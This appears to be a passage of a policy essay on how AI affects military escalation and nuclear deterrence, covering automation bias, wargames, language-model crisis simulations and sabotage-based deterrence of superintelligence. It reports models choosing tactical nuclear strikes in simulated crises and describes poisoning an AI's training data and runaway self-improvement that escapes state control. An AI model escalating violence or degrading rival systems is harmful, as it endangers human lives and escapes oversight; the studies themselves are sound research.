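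A small loss of care in checking alarms matters because a crisis can produce many of them. In a hypothetical crisis, warning software raises 30 false alarms. If officers have ten minutes for each and catch 99 in 100, the chance that at least one gets past them is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. If they have one minute and catch 90 in 100, the chance is 96 per cent. These figures are invented, and real officers would probably grow warier after the first few false alarms. Whatever the true figures, review can stop the original mistake much more easily than the response to it, because once one side has fired in error, the other side's sensors detect a real attack and a careful officer will confirm it.

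Something similar happened in finance in May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. Most of the loss soon reversed, and regulators then required exchanges to halt trading in a share whose price moves too fast. States have no regulator above them that could halt a battle in the same way.

### Why the person in charge may miss the error

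Image-recognition programs learn from examples, and they are least reliable on things unlike those examples, such as a new type of vehicle or a familiar one under snow or netting. They may give no sign of an error. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that AI errors now often look like plausible answers rather than obvious breakdowns. War produces many unfamiliar cases, and neither the United States nor China has data from a modern war against the other. An enemy will also cause errors on purpose. Many experts quoted in a RAND paper worried that an adversary could hack even a very capable system, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs. One flaw can also affect every unit running the same software at once, whereas tired sentries seldom all make the same mistake.

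Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

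People also sometimes trust automated systems too little, a mistake researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to measure how readily people defer to a machine. Each respondent had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

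Respondents changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 19 per cent for the people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those in the middle and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity with AI makes people overconfident in it. Much of the advice was correct, so these percentages measure reliance rather than error.

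Kahn and colleagues then gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier respondents who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers, compared with 23 per cent for the civilians. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Training may explain why the cadets changed fewer answers than the civilians. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent, and Horowitz and Kahn had found that people who do well in practice generally take less advice. None of the participants was exhausted, under fire or working through a long list of targets.

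Better software does not remove the problem. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review in which people made more automation errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Users of a targeting program that is right 99 times out of 100 may stop checking its output. The best remedies make people verify the output, which takes up the time the software was supposed to save.

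### A wargame with fast machines

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND tested some of these fears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In their wargame, players represented China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future crisis where all sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the main moves.

The players representing China followed their AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side did not understand its purpose, and the blockade failed. China then began a submarine campaign and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down the uncrewed aircraft, and the allies replied by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties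 and withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. In the published sequence of events, though, speed seems less important than two other causes. The Americans could not work out what an AI-designed blockade was for, and China's players thought that sinking an uncrewed ship was a modest step. Planners can discover an overlooked path to war from a single game, but they cannot learn how likely that path is, because other players might have chosen differently.

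*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has a stronger design. In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies. They generally tried to combine diplomatic, economic and military tools whatever they believed about the rival's AI. This is good evidence against the idea that leaders will panic merely because a rival has AI. It is weaker evidence about machine-speed escalation, because the games did not let fast systems act on their own.

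### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, which generate text, cannot launch a weapon unless somebody connects them to one. But officers already use them for analysis and planning, so the advice they generate in a crisis matters.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran one of the first systematic tests of whether language models escalate conflicts. Eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three opening situations. They scored each action by severity, from −2 for calming a dispute to 60 for using nuclear weapons. In the situation with no initial conflict, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. All the models built up their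 armed forces, although the rules rewarded disarmament with benefits such as political stability.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally used nuclear weapons in these tests, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. In a version of GPT-4 without safety training, about 7 per cent of all actions were nuclear. The researchers offered the experiment as a proof of concept, and it had no human players for comparison. They suggest that the models may have learned from scholarship that covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down. All five models are now obsolete, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

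In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and national security experts responded to a US-China crisis scenario. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models gave many of the same answers as the experts but were significantly more aggressive. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation.

Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games, two models each led a nuclear-armed state through a crisis loosely based on the early Cold War. Every turn, each model announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model could see the other's action until both had chosen.

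The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, and de-escalated only by reducing the violence.

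In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against the other two models. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six of eight, often by escalating suddenly near the end. An officer who tested such a model only with unhurried questions could therefore get a misleading picture of its advice in an emergency.

Payne also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than intended, and the opponent saw only the result. Two of the three all-out wars began this way. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen nuclear strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into a full attack. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

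Panda and Reddie (2026) observed in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that these experiments brought alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. The rules of Payne's game partly explain the escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough gain won the game, so escalating was often good play. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are few and that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios they came with. Stronger models have since replaced all three, and he notes that nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear use. His results are still a good reason to test a model under deadlines, and with accidents, before asking it for advice in a crisis.

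### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Armies at war already use AI to recommend targets. Ukrainian forces use the programs Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and suggest courses of action, according to Kahn and her co-authors. The American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, analyses images and other data to identify targets. Before 2026, an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, which left each person responsible for work that about a hundred had once shared.

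In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces struck thousands of targets in a short time. Anthropic's model Claude was also used in the bombing campaign, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. These accounts cover speed and volume, but not how often the recommendations were wrong or how long anyone examined each one, and both facts are needed to judge whether human control was real.

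The fiercest dispute is about Israel's use of two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected fighters. Early reports alleged that Lavender produced names and that officers had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and her co-authors think this was probably incorrect. Relying on later reporting, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders had decided to require before a strike. They do not examine the controversy in enough detail to settle it. If they are right, responsibility lies more with the people who set that threshold than with the software, but the strikes would be no more accurate.

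These three wars suggest that a war can widen faster when software supplies targets more quickly than people used to. A commander who once ran out of targets after a few days may now have thousands more, and it takes a political decision to stop. The wars are weak evidence about accidental war, because none of them began with a software error.

### What competition does to tests and limits

Users learn when to distrust a system through testing. The West Point cadets relied more on advisers that they believed were well tested, which is sensible only if those advisers really were. An armed force that deploys software before testing it properly cannot tell its officers how far to trust it. But a government that believes it must stay ahead is reluctant to lose time to testing, and Hegseth's strategy includes slow testing policies among the "blockers" to remove.

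The same strategy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused because it wanted to keep prohibiting the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

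On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut ties with it. A few days earlier he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology.

Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended these measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond and misused a law about sabotage. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, officials had kept discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive work, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. But National Law Review's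 *Anthropic v. DoW* explains that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

A month later, on 25 September, the government won a parallel case in Washington under a different rule. A federal appeals court held by two votes to one that the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

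Neither court decided whether the two limits were wise. The Pentagon has a reasonable point that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights, and that commanders need to know their software will carry out orders during an operation. This argument would hold even if China had no AI, so the dispute can't be attributed to competition alone. Competition does affect what happens next, because the Pentagon has other suppliers. If one company loses its contract for insisting on limits, the others learn that they could lose theirs for doing the same. Company contracts are therefore a poor place for rules about autonomous weapons, which leaves only the limits that governments set for themselves.

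### The case that AI makes escalation less likely

Wars have often begun or spread because leaders were badly informed, and AI could inform them better. A system that combines satellite pictures, radio traffic and ship movements might show that a supposed invasion fleet is returning to port. The crew of the *Vincennes* rejected a correct reading from a machine and shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think. If software finishes in five minutes work that used to take an hour, a president with an hour to decide has 55 minutes left. But a government can also use the time saved to strike sooner, and in the Iran war at least some of it went into hitting more targets.

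More precise weapons may also keep a conflict small. A strike that destroys one launcher and spares the barracks beside it gives the other side less to avenge. But leaders who expect few deaths may be more willing to order a strike, and a precise weapon can still hit the wrong target if the information used to aim it is wrong.

Using machines can also reduce the pressure on leaders to retaliate, because losing one need not kill anyone. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it would have killed about 150 people and was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided differently if a pilot had died. But in RAND's wargame, the players representing China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft freely because nobody was aboard.

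RAND concluded from that game that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can stop to reconsider and losing a machine matters less than losing a person. The American and Japanese side came closest to this. China did nearly the reverse, leaving many decisions to AI while putting crews at risk. The more cautious allies lost the initiative and withdrew their fleets, and China declared victory. A planner who expected to fight would be tempted to copy China, even though RAND's conclusion favors the allied approach for avoiding a war.

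## Nuclear deterrence, preventive attack and a decisive lead

The realists' best example of enemies keeping each other safe is the later Cold War, when neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. Each had a second-strike capability, the ability to answer any nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. A government with that ability can safely wait in a crisis, and its rival gains nothing by firing first. This could change if AI let one great power find and destroy another's nuclear forces in a single attack, or shoot down the surviving missiles when they were launched.

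### Why mutual vulnerability protects a state

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon explains that a country with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield, whereas an army once had to defeat the other side's army before it could reach them. His example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and 2 per cent as many as China. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by either. Now its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and the United States has been unable to end the North Korean nuclear programme despite having thousands more warheads.

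Nuclear weapons do not rule out war between the states that have them. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. This is reassuring for a country defending its own territory, but less so for Taiwan, because China may care more about Taiwan than the United States does. Mutual vulnerability also does not protect nuclear powers from a false alarm.

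The superpowers never fully accepted their own vulnerability. As a letter in the journal Inference points out, both kept the options of using nuclear weapons first on the battlefield and of striking the other's nuclear forces, and believed that limited missile defences could be useful. A planner who hopes that AI will find enemy submarines is therefore continuing a search that failed throughout the Cold War.

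### What AI could do to nuclear forces

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists ways this search might now succeed. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They fear AI that makes the ocean "transparent" by revealing where nuclear submarines are, pinpoints mobile missile launchers, or makes missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. A state that managed this would have what they call a strategic monopoly. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for example, suddenly wreck a rival's power and water systems but could not stop its missiles.

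Submarines are hard to destroy because water hides them. AI could help find them by picking out faint traces in data from many sensors. But to disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find nearly all its nuclear weapons and destroy them at about the same time. Suppose a country has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹¹⁰, or 33 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it is 90 per cent, and a single surviving submarine can destroy many cities. These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A sensor network that revealed every submarine at once would improve the attacker's chances, but a fault in it could make the whole attack fail.

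Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack. An AI system might estimate the chance of success, but its owners could not check the estimate. He also draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer, and that defenders can make the task harder with decoys. A country that feared for its submarines could move some to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

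Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be harder still, because an attacker can add cheap decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if AI perfected a shield such as the Trump administration's planned Golden Dome, an enemy could deliver its weapons another way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself over long distances, apparently in part because of American missile defences and Washington's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited such defences. Fearon also suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

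A cyberattack on command systems would instead prevent leaders from ordering retaliation. The effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from outside networks as far as possible and protecting the necessary radio messages with printed tables of random codes. This would help, but isolation is not a complete defence. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, reached machines with no internet connection.

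Some of these countermeasures would preserve deterrence but create serious risks. A missile that takes no instructions after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back. Thieves or terrorists could find a bomb hidden in a foreign city, and its discovery during a crisis could start a war. Fearon concedes that arms racing to restore a second-strike capability could bring new dangers as well as costs. An attempt to escape mutual vulnerability could therefore fail and leave both countries in more danger than before.

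### How far Fearon's argument reaches

Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival and would give it only limited power to coerce one. If he is right, fear of coming second is a poor reason to start a crash programme or attack the other side's laboratories. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that Washington and Beijing share.

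Against this, Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who wonder whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear force may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we may imagine any capability at all, no policy can protect against it. Racing would make no sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. This is a good answer to people who want to win the race, but it does not make superintelligence any less dangerous.

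Leaders act on what they believe, which poses a harder problem. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that expectations about AI matter more for stability than its real effects. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads and the United States has thousands, so a Chinese leader has more reason than an American one to fear a disarming strike. A mistaken report that American AI had found China's submarines could tempt that leader to fire early. Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely, though he accepts that mutual fear in a crisis could be dangerous. He proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy, but building submarines takes years while software can improve in months, so there could be a period in which fear of a disarming strike is reasonable.

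Hidden cyberattacks could make leaders either more or less willing to fight. Fearon expects a government that cannot be sure its systems are clean to lose confidence in any complex operation, which would mildly favor peace. Rendall and colleagues worry about a government that does not know an enemy is already inside its systems and enters a confrontation expecting to win. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether commanders suspect an intrusion, and a competent intruder will try to keep them from suspecting one.

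### Attacking because the future looks worse

A state fights a preventive war when it attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 1 to each of them, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war. State A can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting today. Once B has better AI, A's chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent. B could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it would accept no less in a settlement, leaving A at most 0.3. A therefore does better by attacking now. A might prefer a deal to keep sharing equally, and B would gladly promise one, but no authority above the two states could enforce it once B was much stronger.

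Nuclear weapons greatly increase the damage each side would suffer in a war. If that damage were 10 instead of 0.1, A would do better to give up the whole prize than to fight. This is the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would start a war over AI, and it holds unless leaders come to believe that falling behind would be as bad as a nuclear war.

RAND's main work on this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It considers the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. In passages quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), it finds attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect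 rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders who believed all this, and thought they could strike without starting a general war, "might roll the iron dice". If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, the state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge that war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible explanation is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better means of attack, while a state trying to stop a rival has to act on an uncertain forecast. If they are right, an American victory in the race would not end the danger, because Washington would then have to decide whether to attack China's programme before China caught up.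 No state has been in this position, so the finding rests on theory and scenarios.

China may also be less alarmed than the theory assumes. Mueller suggests that it could be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, then copy what they did and put it to use faster. It might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's system. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

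The United States has faced a similar choice with China before. In the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks and his co-authors, it seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they note that President Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would then be an even more dangerous place.

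### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the threat of preventive attack into a source of stability. They argue that one state's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether the state keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait. Each government expects a bid for dominance to end in sabotage, so it does not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe that the great powers are already in it.

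The main aim of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* is to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The paper's example is one AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. According to the paper, a state that started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

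Sabotage would escalate in stages. A state would start by spying on a rival laboratory's messages, phones and buildings. It could then tamper with training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. If that did not work, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They doubt that a state could protect itself by putting its computers underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

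Several measures are supposed to keep the arrangement from turning into a war. Governments should make clear which actions would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They should also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots, and agree not to fortify their data centres. The agreement not to fortify is modelled on the ABM Treaty, in which each superpower limited its own missile defences so that the other could be confident of its ability to retaliate.

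### Would the threat of sabotage work?

A state that threatens sabotage has to know when to carry it out. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies and satellites can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A large chip purchase might equally be for an ordinary cloud service. Monitoring many laboratories at once would strain any intelligence agency, and the spying could look like an attempt to steal the technology.

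Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real bids for superintelligence are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival makes a bid in one year out of 20, and that an intelligence agency notices 90 per cent of real bids but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Over 200 years there would be 10 bids, 9 of which the agency would notice, and 19 false alarms. Only about a third of the alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that was not making a bid.

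The red line is also unclear. In *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis worries that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Its start could also be hard to identify. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, as Rendall and colleagues note, so a recursion might begin with small increases in their share of the work.

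Sabotage might also fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, which makes the threat hard to believe. This objection depends partly on how future AI developers train their models, because an attacker would not need to hit hundreds of sites if a bid for superintelligence depended on a few enormous data centres. In an earlier critique of MAIM, Mazarr and two colleagues pointed out that a state that stops its programme loses it just as surely as one whose rival wrecks it, so the threat gives little reason to stop. They also feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side looking for signs of a breakthrough and ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

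The most basic objection to MAIM is that sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, gives states a reason to strike first. Neither side gains by destroying the other's cities first, because doing so does not protect its own, but a state that destroys a rival's data centre early removes the threat it fears. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

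Hendrycks and Khoja replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They mainly argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce the danger. They accept that MAIM is unlike nuclear deterrence, since it doesn't depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible, and it needs to last only some years, until governments have something more reliable. They add that even a rival that pressed on would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods.

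They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. They say most forecasts put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to act. If talks fail, a state can use a first act of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line.

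Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist without their doctrine, and their comparison with cyber deterrence is a fair reply to demands for an exact threshold. Their argument that sabotage sends a message is weaker. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends attacks that a laboratory could mistake for ordinary training failures, and a government that thinks its model has a bug has not been warned. Open sabotage does send a message, but it also invites retaliation. Covert sabotage is therefore better at slowing a rival down than at deterring it, and the methods that deter are the most likely to lead to war.

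The critics propose resilience. Burdette and Demelash would spread AI development over many protected sites, so that no attack could stop it. Mazarr would add formal promises that neither country will attack the other's AI programme, close monitoring and enough investment to keep up. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends preparing to withstand whatever happens instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. These measures would reduce the temptation to strike first, but they would also make a real bid for superintelligence harder to stop, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortified data centres.

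The best policy therefore depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, with progress in some fields long before others, so no single moment would give one side complete control. In that case resilience is clearly the better policy. If AI that improves itself could put one country years ahead in a few months, a way to stop that process would be worth having. Nobody knows which is right, so a government could reasonably protect its ordinary AI services and also accept inspection of its largest training sites.

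### What deterrence implies for the race

None of these arguments makes a good case for seeking dominance. If Fearon is right, even a very large lead in AI would not let the United States disarm China, so the lead is worth much less than its advocates suppose. If he is wrong, and a lead could break the nuclear balance, pursuing it gives China its strongest reason to attack or sabotage American programmes before they succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who want the United States to compete hard in chips and drones, reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for much the same reason.

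The arguments support competing enough to keep submarines hidden and command systems secure. Conventional forces also matter, because it is doubtful that nuclear weapons would protect Taiwan. But a state that dominated its rival would have removed the mutual vulnerability that makes nuclear deterrence work.

A state that wants this kind of safety has to leave its rival some of it too. This means limiting the uses of AI that most threaten the rival's ability to strike back, such as tracking its submarines or breaking into its nuclear command systems. Such limits would not require goodwill, because an American president who gave up the means to disarm China would make a frightened Chinese leader less likely to fire first.

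## Common security and governance for the common good

Common security is the idea that a state is safer when its rival also feels safe. It comes from an international commission that met during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden who returned to office in 1982, led the commission. Its 17 members included one American, former secretary of state Cyrus Vance, and one Soviet, Georgi Arbatov, who sat on the Communist Party's Central Committee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions*.

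### The Palme Commission

The commission concluded in *Common Security* (1982) that nobody could win a nuclear war and that talk of fighting a limited one was dangerous. It also argued that a country's safety depends on its adversaries' reactions as well as its own forces. SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a collection of papers from a Stockholm peace research institute, quotes the commission's conclusion that "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense". The commission wanted safety to rest on "a commitment to joint survival" instead of the threat of mutual destruction.

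Herz and Jervis had already explained how one state's defences frighten another. Palme's commission applied their explanation to policy, arguing that before deploying a weapon, a government should ask what the other side will fear and how it will respond. The commission proposed, for example, a zone in Central Europe without nuclear weapons. Both alliances kept short-range nuclear weapons near the border between them, where a retreating commander might have fired them to avoid losing them. Moving them back would have reduced each side's firepower somewhat but given both more time to think.

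The report changed little at first. SIPRI held a conference on it in September 1983, just after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and in the same month as Petrov's false alarm. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and soon spoke of security in terms close to Palme's. In 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles, and in 1988 he announced large unilateral cuts in Soviet forces.

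How much credit Palme's commission deserves for this is disputed. The International Trade Union Confederation's *Common Security 2022* (2022) says the commission's report helped inspire Gorbachev and Reagan to negotiate an end to the Cold War. Global Policy Forum's *Peace & Common Security* goes further and calls common security the guiding concept of the disarmament talks. Both texts come from campaigners who want governments to adopt the doctrine again. Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, was closer to the decisions, and he gave a central role to "new thinking", Gorbachev's name for his new approach to foreign policy. But Chernyaev had reason to credit ideas he had worked on himself. According to a Hoover Institution publication, the debate in the West is about how far pressure, especially from the United States, forced Gorbachev to act.

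The Soviet economy was already in trouble under Leonid Brezhnev, who kept arming, so economic weakness cannot by itself explain why Gorbachev cut his forces. The doctrine of common security cannot explain it alone either, because Soviet leaders had known of it since 1982 and done little with it. Most likely the cost of the contest made Soviet leaders look for a way out, and common security gave them one they could defend at home. Palme thought governments would need prompting, and wrote in his introduction to the report that disarmament would come about only through the political will of people in many parts of the world, according to the Institute of Europe in Moscow.

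Campaigners revived the doctrine in the Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* (2022), published a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion is a hard case for the doctrine because Russia attacked even though Ukraine could not have conquered it. Common security can help two governments that arm because they fear each other, but it offers little protection from a government that wants its neighbour's land.

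### Garcia's alternative to an AI cold war

Denise Garcia applied similar reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Wars* (2021), where she called on governments to stop an emerging "AI cold war". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had just urged the United States to embrace competition in the technology, and Garcia replied that this repeated the failed and enormously expensive strategy of the Cold War. That arms race produced 70,000 nuclear weapons that nobody could use, and governments later destroyed all but 13,410. She wanted the money spent on preventing pandemics and climate disasters, and pointed out that the United States had suffered 704 such disasters since 1990, more than any other country. She also asked President Biden to listen to the roughly 4,500 AI and robotics researchers who had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous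 weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Garcia's figures support part of her case. Governments got rid of about four-fifths of their nuclear warheads, and no nuclear power attacked another as a result, so those warheads had probably added little safety. But the figures do not show that the remaining fifth are useless, and a realist would say that they keep the peace. Garcia credits the long peace since 1945 to the American-led system of international law, but the effect of that system is hard to separate from the effect of nuclear weapons. Some critics of the race also reject the phrase "AI cold war". Hertie School's *Is there an AI cold war?* summarises the argument of Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova, who accept that there are genuine security concerns but find little evidence for a contest with only two sides.

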